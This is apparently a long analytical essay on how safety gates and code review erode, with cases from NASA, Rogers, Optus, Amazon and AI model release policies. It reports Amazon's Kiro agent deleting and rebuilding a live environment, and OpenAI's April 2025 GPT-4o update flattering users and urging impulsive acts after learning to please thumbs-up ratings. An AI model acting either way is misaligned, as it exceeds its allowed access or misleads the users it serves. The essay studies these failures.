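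*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) extended the work to natural hazards such as hurricanes. Its abstract, quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015), reports that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimate the danger and take more risk, while those who see the same event as a disaster that almost happened become more cautious. This is some support for the result in a second setting, but two of the three researchers also ran the 2008 study, so it is not an independent replication. Students in a simulation also have much less to lose than an engineer responsible for a live system, so the experiments are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size at work.

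*Normalization of deviance*, Luu's essay about software companies, shows how a near miss can look like a success. A developer at one of Azure's competitors was certain a configuration change was correct and released it even though it had failed its tests. When it also failed on the canary machines, the developer overrode that check too. The configuration was technically correct, but it exposed a bug in other software, and only luck kept that bug from being as severe as one that had caused a large Azure outage. The developer could easily have concluded from this that the tests were too strict.

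### What a clean record proves

If a bypass has a probability p of causing a disaster, the chance that n bypasses in a row cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 2% and n = 30, that is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. A team with this fairly dangerous habit is therefore more likely than not to get through 30 bypasses without a disaster.

The calculation also works in reverse. The highest failure rate compatible with n clean runs at 95% confidence is the rate at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time. This limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n once n is above about 30. After 30 clean runs, the limit is 9.5%.

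| Clean runs in a row | Chance of this record if 2% of runs fail | Highest failure rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 45% |
| 10 | 82% | 26% |
| 30 | 55% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 13% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. That record was compatible with a failure rate of almost 12%. In all, the shuttle had two fatal accidents in 135 flights, about 1.5%. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 70%.

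Clean runs are still evidence of lower risk. Suppose a team thinks the chance that a bypass causes disaster is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1%, an average of 1.05%. After 30 clean runs, it should put the chance of the higher rate at 36%, and its average estimate should fall by only a quarter, to about 0.8%. A check that was clearly worth keeping before those runs is therefore probably still worth keeping.

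All these calculations assume that the next release resembles the earlier ones. If it is riskier in some relevant way, even 300 clean runs may be almost no evidence that it is safe. CrowdStrike's four earlier rules had this problem because none of them had used the faulty field. Likewise, Challenger's joints were at about 31°F (−1°C) at launch, 22 degrees Fahrenheit colder than on any earlier flight.

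NASA could have learned more from its record by looking at damage as well as disasters. On the night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of only the damaged flights, which showed no obvious pattern. The Presidential Commission included the undamaged flights and found heat damage to the seals between segments on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. The evidence is a little weaker than that figure suggests, because the Commission chose the dividing line afterwards, but it is still a strong warning.

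Companies can use the same method with their own releases. A team that records error spikes, failed canary tests and last-minute repairs will learn much more from 30 releases than one that records only outages.

### The Rogers outage of July 2022

*Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (Xona Partners, 2024), an independent review for Canada's telecom regulator, gives the fullest public account of the outage at the telecom operator Rogers.

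Rogers's mobile and fixed-line services shared one core network, and in 2022 the company was upgrading it in seven phases. Its staff rated the initial change "High" risk. Later changes received a "Medium" rating, and by phase six the company's risk-rating algorithm had lowered the rating to "Low" because the earlier phases had succeeded. Changes rated "Low" didn't need extra scrutiny, more senior approval or a laboratory test.

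In phase six, engineers removed a filter to tidy up the configuration of the distribution routers, which connect customers' local networks to the core. The filter had stopped these routers from passing the internet's full list of routes to the core routers, which normally handled a far smaller list and had no limit on how many routes they would accept.

Engineers removed the filter at 4:43 a.m. on 8 July. Within two minutes the core began to fail, and mobile, internet and home phone services stopped across Canada. More than 12 million customers lost service, including Interac, which runs electronic payments. The phone masts still worked, so phones did not switch to another operator, and many people couldn't reach 9-1-1.

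The failure also hindered the repair. Engineers normally reached the routers through the network that had just crashed, and most staff relied on Rogers phones, so the company had to send out competitors' SIM cards. Staff had made several changes that night, and the response team suspected two of them, including one marked "Completed – No Issues". Xona Partners found that Rogers needed about 14 hours to identify the cause. Service returned gradually, and the outage officially ended at 7:00 the next morning, after 26 hours.

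The success of the first five phases was weak evidence that phase six would succeed. The published report redacts most details of those phases, but they almost certainly did not include removing this filter from live distribution routers, since that would probably have crashed the network earlier. Their success may have shown that the team was competent and had planned the upgrade well, but it could not show what the core routers would do with the full list of routes.

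Even five identical changes would have been too few, because five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 45%, as the table above shows. The early phases had also gone ahead under higher ratings, presumably with more checks. Rogers used their success to justify examining the next change less, but it was weak grounds because people had examined the earlier changes closely.

The low rating also meant that the change skipped laboratory testing, which was the best chance of discovering that the rating was wrong. A test with realistic routers and a full list of routes would probably have shown the overload. Xona Partners considered the low rating contrary to industry practice, which is to treat this kind of routing change as high-risk and test it first.

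Rogers has since replaced the algorithm, and the new one would have rated the change "High". Laboratory testing can now lower a change's rating. This is a much better basis than past success, because testing checks the change itself. Xona Partners warns that the new algorithm is complex and that its effectiveness will become clear only with use. Rogers also added overload protection to its core routers, which is probably the more dependable fix because it works even if somebody misjudges a change.

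Like Rogers, the Australian operator Optus was reassured by earlier successful upgrades before another upgrade disrupted emergency calls in 2025.

### Objections to the theory

People mostly talk about normalization of deviance after an accident. If Challenger had landed safely, many engineers might have described NASA's acceptance of O-ring erosion as sound judgement. Vaughan notes that many parts of the shuttle showed anomalies on every flight. NASA accepted a large number of these anomalies, and two of them each led to the loss of a crew. An organisation's acceptance of an anomaly is therefore a poor predictor of disaster.

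Her main evidence also comes from two accidents at one agency. Like a collection of postmortems, it leaves out organisations that accepted anomalies and had no accident. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining how people stop noticing a risk than for estimating that risk.

Another objection is that workarounds often keep a system running. Luu describes a hospital that required a second nurse to enter a password and witness the disposal of leftover medicine. The rule was meant to prevent theft, but it took time on a busy ward. In another case, a health worker skipped gloves when looking for a baby's vein, to avoid repeated needle sticks. These people had sensible reasons, and a manager who only punished them would learn nothing about the rule.

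Well-meant workarounds can still be unsafe, though. Luu also describes an engineer who tried to spare customers a wider slowdown by sending a fix for a slow database service to every machine at once. The fix exposed a bug and caused a global outage. Luu argues that strict release rules exist because people are bad at predicting how failures spread, and that the rules look pointless to people for the same reason.

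Vaughan agrees that people may break a rule without being careless, because they find it unclear, don't know about it, or think it conflicts with safety. She recommended that the US Forest Service use anonymous questionnaires to find out which rules firefighters broke and why. A software company could ask the same about its deployment gates. If most of a team avoids one check, it may well be badly designed.

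A rule can also stay in force after the reason for it is gone. A company might require a week of trials because its old software leaked memory slowly, and keep the requirement after replacing that software. Keeping every old rule delays useful releases, and staff learn that some rules don't matter. A company therefore needs a legitimate way to relax its gates.

### Telling justified relaxation from drift

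The best evidence for relaxing a gate usually comes from the faulty releases it stopped. Suppose a company runs each change on a few servers for 24 hours and wants to shorten the trial to four. Over two years the trial caught 60 faulty releases, all within the first four hours. By the same formula as before, the shorter trial would probably miss at most about 5% of the faults that the longer one catches. Counting 2,000 successful releases would not show whether four hours is enough, because good releases succeed however long the trial lasts.

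This evidence supports a shorter trial only for similar changes. If all 60 faults were in website code, the company has learned little about database changes, which may take longer to go wrong. Rogers's algorithm had no such limit, so success with one kind of work lowered the rating of another.

A justified relaxation also changes the rule openly. The company writes down the old standard, the new one and the reason for the change, and someone with no stake in the next release approves it. With drift, the rule usually stays in place while people make exceptions, comparing each one with the last. At NASA, Mulloy both imposed the launch constraint and waived it, and he was also responsible for having the boosters ready to fly. A reviewer who compared each flight with the original standard would have seen how far the agency had moved from it.

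The company should also decide in advance what would make it restore the old rule. In the example, it could bring back the full trial after one serious fault that appears between the fourth and the 24th hour, and keep it until engineers understand the fault. To detect such a fault, the company has to monitor each change for the full 24 hours, even after releasing it to everyone.

NASA could have used its calculated maximum for O-ring erosion as a limit for grounding the shuttle. It had justified flying with erosion by calculating that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches, which a later model lowered to 0.070. A ring from the April 1985 flight had lost 0.171 inches, so the calculation was wrong. The Presidential Commission found that the top-level review in July discussed the damage, blamed the leak test and proposed a higher test pressure, but did not mention that the erosion had far exceeded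 the prediction. If NASA had agreed beforehand to stop flying when erosion passed the calculated maximum, managers would have had to ground the shuttle or openly abandon their own limit.

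## How approval becomes a formality

Approval can become a formality that no longer affects what gets released when reviewers have more changes to read than they have time for. This can happen even if nobody relaxes a rule or relies on luck.

### How much time each review gets

Suppose nine developers each spend two hours a day reviewing colleagues' changes, or 18 hours in all. If the team produces 36 changes a day, each change can get 30 minutes of review. At 360 changes a day, each gets three minutes. For a 60-line change, that is three seconds a line, which is enough to read the code but rarely enough to work out what it does.

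A team whose output doubles from 36 to 72 changes a day can let the extra changes queue. If each review still takes 30 minutes, 720 changes will be waiting after 20 working days, and clearing them would take another 20 days even with no new changes coming in. The team can instead double its reviewers from 9 to 18, although the new reviewers would know the code less well. At 360 changes a day, it would need 90 reviewers.

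Otherwise the team can skim, exempt some changes from review, or hand part of the work to an automated reviewer. The table compares these choices for 72 changes a day, using illustrative assumptions that a 30-minute review catches 60% of faulty changes and a 15-minute review catches 40%.

| Response | Faulty changes that escape |
|---|---|
| Review everything for 30 minutes, with a growing queue or twice the reviewers | 40% |
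| Skim everything in 15 minutes | 60% |
| Exempt half the changes at random and review the rest for 30 minutes | 70% |
| Exempt the half that contains only a tenth of the faults | 46% |
| Use an automated reviewer that catches half the faults, then skim | 30–50% |

Exempting changes from review works much better than skimming if the team can tell which changes are safe, and worse if it can't. The result for automation depends on whether the software and the people skimming the changes catch the same faults. If they miss different faults, 30% escape. If the people catch only faults the software has already caught, 50% escape.

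Skimming is probably the most common response to a heavy review load because nobody has to decide on it. A busy reviewer can start skimming alone, whereas a queue is visible to everyone, adding reviewers requires a budget, and exempting changes requires a policy. A colleague is usually waiting for the answer, and a skimmed approval looks the same in the log as a careful one.

### Why reviewers miss rare faults

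Even reviewers with enough time tend to miss rare faults. The psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. Volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in 100 did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites this fourfold increase.

Later experiments found the same pattern. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. Training doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists studies in which radiologists and airport screeners were more likely to miss targets, and drivers were more likely to miss road hazards, when these were rare.

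One explanation for why people miss rare targets is that those who keep answering "nothing there" start to answer faster, before they have finished looking. Another is that their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. Both explanations can be true, because a person whose mind has wandered can still give the usual answer.

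The effect is hard to correct. Wolfe and other colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Inserting short bursts with many targets and telling people how they had done was the only remedy that helped them find more of the rare targets, but it also produced more false alarms.

Code reviewers face some of the same conditions. Most changes are fine, so a reviewer who approves everything will nearly always be right. About 8% of the patches that Mozilla rushed into Firefox broke something, which is within the range where the experiments found high miss rates. Something similar happens to developers who learn to dismiss failing tests.

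But reviewing code differs from searching a picture for a known shape. The reviewer has to understand what the change does, which takes minutes instead of seconds, and can ask the author a question or run the code. Many software faults also can't be seen in the change itself because they depend on another part of the system. The experiments are good evidence that long runs of sound changes dull people's attention, but the fourfold figure should not be applied to code.

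Making faults rarer is still worthwhile, even if reviewers then miss a larger share of them. In 1,000 images with targets in half of them, a 7% miss rate leaves 35 targets unnoticed. With targets in 1% of the images, a 30% miss rate leaves three. The danger is that a team will credit the reviewer for that low number and cut back on whatever was keeping faults rare, such as its tests.

### More code for the same reviewers

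AI coding tools have made limited review time a practical problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

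The company's total number of pull requests rose even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose by only 50%, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than tripled.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at around half. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

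These percentages understate the change because the total was growing. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, but reviewers couldn't keep up with the growth in the total.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to add. Reviewers also don't seem to have given AI-written code less scrutiny than other code. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. The volume of work explains the thinner review better than blind trust in AI does.

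*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026, the number of comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of its early 2024 level on those pull requests and to 36% on AI-assisted ones. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was also typically about eight percentage points lower.

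A steady review rate with half as many comments could mean that approval is becoming a formality, but there are more innocent explanations. Automated checks may now catch the small faults that people used to comment on, and AI tools may write longer code for the same job, which lowers the number of comments per line.

In open-source projects, the contributors who know the code least may be getting the lightest review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that developers who did not own the code they were changing submitted 67.5% of the pull requests that people wrote with AI. Projects approved these faster and with less scrutiny than AI-assisted changes from core members. For changes written without AI, the pattern was reversed. Most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review. Some were presumably rejections, which are harmless, but quick approvals of outsiders' changes are hard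 to justify.

Elsewhere, the extra code seems to be piling up before release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Interactive coding agents brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. Yet the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan.

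Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks further along the production chain. Review is probably one of them, but people also have to decide what to build and whether it is ready. Demand may be another limit, because the researchers found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total usage.

If commits rise to 2.8 times their old level and releases to 1.3 times, the average release contains more than twice as many commits. Whoever approves it has more to judge, even though the number of approvals has grown much less than the number of commits. The slower growth in releases therefore doesn't mean that the gates are still working.

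### What reverts can show

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly while output doubled. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the code. If lighter review had let through many obvious faults, both measures should have risen. He and colleagues reasonably read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

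However, many faults never lead to a revert. Developers revert a change only if they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it. A security hole can go unnoticed for years. Code that works but is hard to understand doesn't trigger a revert, although it slows down everyone who edits it later. Once other changes depend on a faulty one, developers usually write a fix instead of undoing it.

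A flat revert rate is also poor evidence of how well review works. Suppose ten in every 100 changes are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of them, so four get through. If better tools halve the faulty changes to five, and hurried reviewers catch only 20%, four still get through. Users see no difference, but the reviewers' detection rate has fallen by two-thirds, and the company will find out only when a worse batch of changes arrives.

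It is also possible that reviewers never caught many serious faults, in which case the company lost little by reviewing less. Earlier studies give this some support, since they found that most review comments concern readability and maintenance. To tell these explanations apart, a company would have to measure what reviewers catch, for example by planting known faults.

### Amazon's outages in 2025 and 2026

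Amazon responded to a series of outages by requiring more approvals. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaked documents, and the company disputes part of the story.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, change a live system the previous December. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in, and a service that customers use to track their spending was down for 13 hours. Amazon said the interruption affected one service in one region and blamed user error, because an engineer had broader access than intended. It also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

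The shopping site then had outages of its own. In March 2026 Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's technology, told staff that its availability had "not been good recently". The Decoder, citing documents obtained by the Financial Times, reports that a briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with AI. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change.

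The leaked documents described other problems besides AI. According to Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, some failures happened where no rule required two people to authorise a change, or where somebody had bypassed that rule. In others, a single change spread widely because the systems that distribute changes had too few safeguards. Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for the most important parts of the site. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the stricter rules covered about 335 systems, including ordering and payments, for 90 days.

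Amazon rejected the claim that AI-written code had caused the outages and blamed "engineering team user error". It told Fortune (2026) that the meeting about the outages was "part of normal business". Amazon said that in one incident an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. But Fortune reports, citing CNBC, that Treadwell admitted in the original note that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

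The two versions conflict less than they seem to, because an engineer who follows bad advice from an AI agent has made an error to which AI contributed. Whether a person or a tool wrote the change also matters less than whether either could release it alone. The leaked documents describe a missing or bypassed second approval, and Amazon responded to the Kiro incident by requiring one, so the evidence for weak approval rules is stronger than the evidence for AI's role.

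Requiring a senior engineer's approval is sensible as a temporary measure, but senior engineers have limited time for review. Suppose one is responsible for four juniors who each open 44 changes a month, as at the company that He and colleagues studied. That is about eight changes a working day, or four hours of review at 30 minutes each. Few senior engineers can spare half of every day, so they would soon spend less time on each review. The rule also gives juniors a reason not to mention that they used AI.

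The 90 days ended around June 2026. For the longer term, Treadwell promised a mix of fixed automatic rules and AI agents that would check changes. Automatic rules are the better way to prevent bypassed approvals, because software can block any release that lacks a second person's approval, but they can't make that person read the release. Few outages during the 90 days would not have proved that the extra approvals worked, because extra steps also reduce the number of changes, and fewer changes cause fewer outages.

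### Does approval from outside the team help?

The best-known evidence against formal approval comes from DORA, a research programme at Google that surveys people who build and run software. Its 2019 report found that organisations requiring approval from outside the team, for example from a manager or a change advisory board, were 2.6 times as likely as other organisations to be in the group with the worst delivery performance. The report found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

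The survey design limits what this proves. About 1,000 people described their own teams at a single point in time. An organisation may set up a board because its releases keep failing, or it may be a bank whose old systems would make it slow under any rules. Respondents also picked their failure rate from broad bands, the lowest being 0 to 15%. At the financial firms in the FCA's review, about 1.6% of changes caused an incident. A board that cut failures from 4% to 2% would be valuable, but DORA's question could not have detected the improvement because both rates fall in the lowest band.

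A change that has to wait for a weekly meeting arrives later. The delay can also make releases riskier, because teams save up their changes for the meeting, and a large batch is harder to examine and undo than a small one.

The FCA counted actual decisions and found that change advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed. At some firms, the board rejected none in 2019. A low rejection rate can mean that approval is a formality, or that teams prepare properly because they know the board will ask questions. A firm could find out which is true by counting the changes that teams withdrew or altered before the meeting.

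DORA recommended replacing outside boards with review by colleagues, supported by automated tests. This was good advice in 2019, when people wrote the code themselves and their colleagues could usually read it as fast as it was written. DORA's 2025 report focused on AI, which 90% of the nearly 5,000 people surveyed used at work. Teams that used more AI delivered faster but had less stable releases. This is another correlation, but it fits the idea that checks have not kept pace with output.

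Formal approval still makes sense in some settings. At a bank, a developer who can write and release a change alone could divert customers' money, and requiring a second person's approval makes that much harder, even if that person is a mediocre reviewer. An approval board can also catch clashes between teams' plans. If a release could harm people outside the company, somebody with the authority to stop it has to weigh that risk, since the team that built it has an interest in going ahead.

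None of these reasons requires a board to approve every change. A company could get most of the benefit by having software enforce the second approval and sending the board only the changes that cross team boundaries or could do serious harm. It would then depend heavily on identifying those changes correctly.

### The Optus upgrade of September 2025

Optus, an Australian telecom operator, had several layers of approval, and all of them failed on the same change. The company had upgraded 15 of a planned 18 firewalls without incident when, on 18 September 2025, work on the 16th blocked emergency calls across South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales for almost 14 hours. Only 150 of 605 attempts to call Triple Zero, the emergency number, connected. Two callers died, according to Slashdot's *Ten Mistakes Marred Firewall Upgrade At Australian Telco,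 Contributing To Two Deaths*.

Optus's board asked Kerry Schott, an experienced executive, to investigate. TelSoc, Australia's telecommunications association, published a detailed account of her report. The 15 earlier successes were weak evidence that the 16th upgrade would succeed. Only six had involved the same type of firewall, and engineers had not cut the equipment off from traffic before starting any of those six. This time an Optus engineer chose to do so "to err on the side of caution".

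Isolating a firewall is safe only if engineers first divert the traffic that normally passes through it. Ordinary calls rerouted automatically, but most emergency calls did not, so the extra precaution caused the outage.

The engineer had checked the plan with a colleague and approved it on 15 September. Optus then sent its contractor, Nokia, a change request with instructions to lock the gateway, which takes it out of use, but no clear instruction to divert traffic. On 17 September Nokia's staff chose a 2022 procedure that did not automatically include a diversion, although they had used a newer one at the same site a few weeks earlier. Nokia told Optus the work would go ahead that night, got no reply, and started.

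Three Nokia engineers had reviewed the chosen procedure, and none noticed that the diversion was missing. Schott's findings establish little else about the review. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) criticises her for showing no curiosity about why all three missed it or how Nokia's engineers normally chose a procedure.

The reviewers probably missed the gap because the procedure looked complete on its own. To see it, they would have had to compare the procedure with the change request or the newer version, and know that this gateway carried emergency calls. Adding reviewers also helps less when they all read the same document in the same way. If three reviewers each catch 60% of such errors independently, about 6% get past all three, but if they all miss the same errors, 40% do. Each may also have read less carefully because two colleagues were reading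 it too.

The change never reached more expert reviewers. Nokia rated it both "urgent" and "no impact", which let it skip a deeper engineering review. Preparation had started on 5 August, so it is hard to see what was urgent six weeks later. The change also avoided Optus's senior change advisory board because the records listed the firewall as low risk. The board might well have approved the upgrade anyway, but there is a fair chance that an engineer who knew the network would have asked where the traffic would go.

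The checks after the change also missed the problem. Nokia's staff assumed the first alert was a side effect of the planned work. Optus opened an incident after a second alert and asked Nokia whether the firewall was involved, but nobody investigated. Engineers checking the result overlooked a rising rate of failed calls, and the figures for emergency calls were national totals that hid the regional failure. Five customers phoned Optus to report the problem, but the staff who answered followed a script and did not pass the reports on.

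Schott blamed carelessness and poor discipline, and criticised "a focus on speed and getting the task done". Optus chair John Arthur told a Senate committee in February 2026 that the company had controls but "they weren't followed", according to TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026). Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer correctly carried out the procedure that Nokia had selected and three colleagues had reviewed.

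The objection is right about the upgrade itself, but Schott is right that the ratings were unjustified. Optus can't fix the review step just by insisting that people follow it, because they did follow it and it found nothing. Schott also thought morale in the offshore operations looked poor and that this might discourage staff from challenging errors. A reviewer who expects trouble for holding up a client's urgent job has a strong reason to approve it.

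Optus is moving its network operations from India back to Australia, which may make it easier for engineers to question each other. The telecom regulator also took Optus to court in July over the failed emergency calls (ACMA, 2026). The most dependable fix is probably the roughly 2,000 test calls that Optus now makes to Triple Zero every day, region by region. That is more than one a minute nationwide, so if calls failed again across several states, some test calls should fail within minutes, regardless of who had approved the change.

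## Commercial pressure on AI model releases

The leading AI companies write most of their own release rules, test their own models and decide whether those models pass. They also want to sell each model soon, because a rival may have a similar one within months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". In July 2026, 1,386 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. These people are well placed to know that the pressure exists, but their statements don't show that it led any company to weaken or bypass a particular gate.

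### Who can let a model through

OpenAI first runs a set of automated capability tests on a new model. Staff set a score for each test in advance, and a result above it suggests that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The Safety Advisory Group uses the results to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study, such as trials by outside experts. The group also weighs other evidence, including how good the tests were, so a high score alone does not block a release.

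The lower threshold, "High", covers abilities that make an existing route to severe harm much easier. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could open a new route to such harm and needs safeguards even during development.

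OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes every final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The company's leadership also appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI therefore hardly needs a waiver procedure, since an ordinary decision by the chief executive has the same effect. This is like letting the manager who booked the advert approve the launch in the earlier online shop example. The chief executive does answer for the consequences, but the board, which can reverse a decision, is the only listed check that doesn't depend on the chief executive.

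OpenAI's rules also exempt many releases. They cover a new or updated model only if it might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks the company hasn't already addressed. They cover an incremental update only if the model's abilities have grown unexpectedly. This sensibly avoids expensive tests, but an update can change a model's behaviour without making it more capable.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. If the required safeguards weren't ready, the two could approve temporary ones that gave the same assurance. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, is organised around a roadmap of safety work and published risk reports, with provisions for outside review.

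Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms and policies, Google DeepMind can deploy a model broadly only after an internal body approves a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the risks are acceptable. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* is positive overall about the latest revision but finds its governance section thin and its outside accountability limited.

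OpenAI mostly decides for itself whether to use outside testing. Under its April 2025 framework, it uses third-party evaluators if it thinks a release warrants them and if they are "available and feasible". It went further in November 2026 with a pilot that places Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes independent evaluation of alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors on site can see how staff reach a decision, which is hard to judge from a finished model. Their right to publish probably matters most, because the company can more easily ignore a private warning.

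### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually frank account of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that passed its formal release gates but made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had given it five major updates to personality and helpfulness in about a year.

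OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's flattery to several changes that had each looked good alone. OpenAI trains its models to produce answers that score highly on a mix of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

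Before release, the update generally did well on automated tests of ability and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update.

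Experienced staff also talked with the model at length, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to act on this vague unease despite the good numbers, and it released the update because users had liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

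No one bypassed a gate here, but the required checks didn't test for this fault, and the only check that found any hint of it was advisory. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call", and there were grounds for that judgement at the time. The company had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, which its A/B tests also measured. A model that has learned to please people will do well on such a test whether or not it is good for them, so the favourable result couldn't resolve the testers' concern.

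Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 31% chance of being faulty, up from 10%. If users like sycophantic updates as much as good ones, a favourable A/B test leaves the chance at 31%. Even if only 60% of faulty updates did well in the test, compared with 90% of good ones, the chance would still be 23%. These numbers are invented, but a vague warning that doubles the estimated risk would easily justify delaying an update by a week when few users are waiting for it.

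OpenAI has since concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to treat hallucination, deception and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, run an early trial with volunteers.

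The new rule is an improvement because it lets the company stop a release on a hunch. NASA's managers refused to delay the Challenger launch on that basis the night before. But the published account doesn't say how much concern is enough to stop a release or who decides. A rule this loose protects users only if the company sometimes delays a release that looks good on every metric. A slower rollout would also have helped protect users, since this one reached everybody in about a day and the problem became clear two days later.

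### Less time for testing

Complaints about hurried tests at OpenAI go back to the original GPT-4o. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

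In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI responded that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its revised safety framework shortly after these reports. In it, OpenAI argues that more frequent releases need tests that can keep up, supplemented by "periodic deeper dives".

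Automation saves time on existing tests. A computer can put thousands of biology questions to a model overnight. Automation helps less with finding abilities that nobody expected, because a tester has to try an approach, study the result and think of a better one. OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do.

The size of the cut in testing time also matters. Suppose testers need 30 days on average to discover a given dangerous ability, and have the same chance of finding it each day until they do. They would almost certainly find it in 180 days, but would have only a 21% chance of finding it in seven. If automation made them three times as fast, their chance in seven days would rise to 50%. They would have to work about 26 times as fast to have the same chance in seven days as in 180.

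There are fair arguments for shorter testing. A new model often resembles its predecessor, so testers don't start from nothing, and the six months spent on GPT-4 may have included a lot of waiting. But OpenAI would have to show that its shorter tests find what the longer ones found. It could run its automated tests for a week on an old model whose dangerous abilities took months to discover, and count how many of those abilities the tests detect.

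OpenAI took longer to rate the cybersecurity risk of its Astra model in 2026. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, and on 1 September, after further tests, it published its conclusion that Astra had. Those 25 days covered one kind of risk in one exceptional model, so they are weak evidence of how much assessment time an ordinary release gets.

### Missing documents and a missing approval

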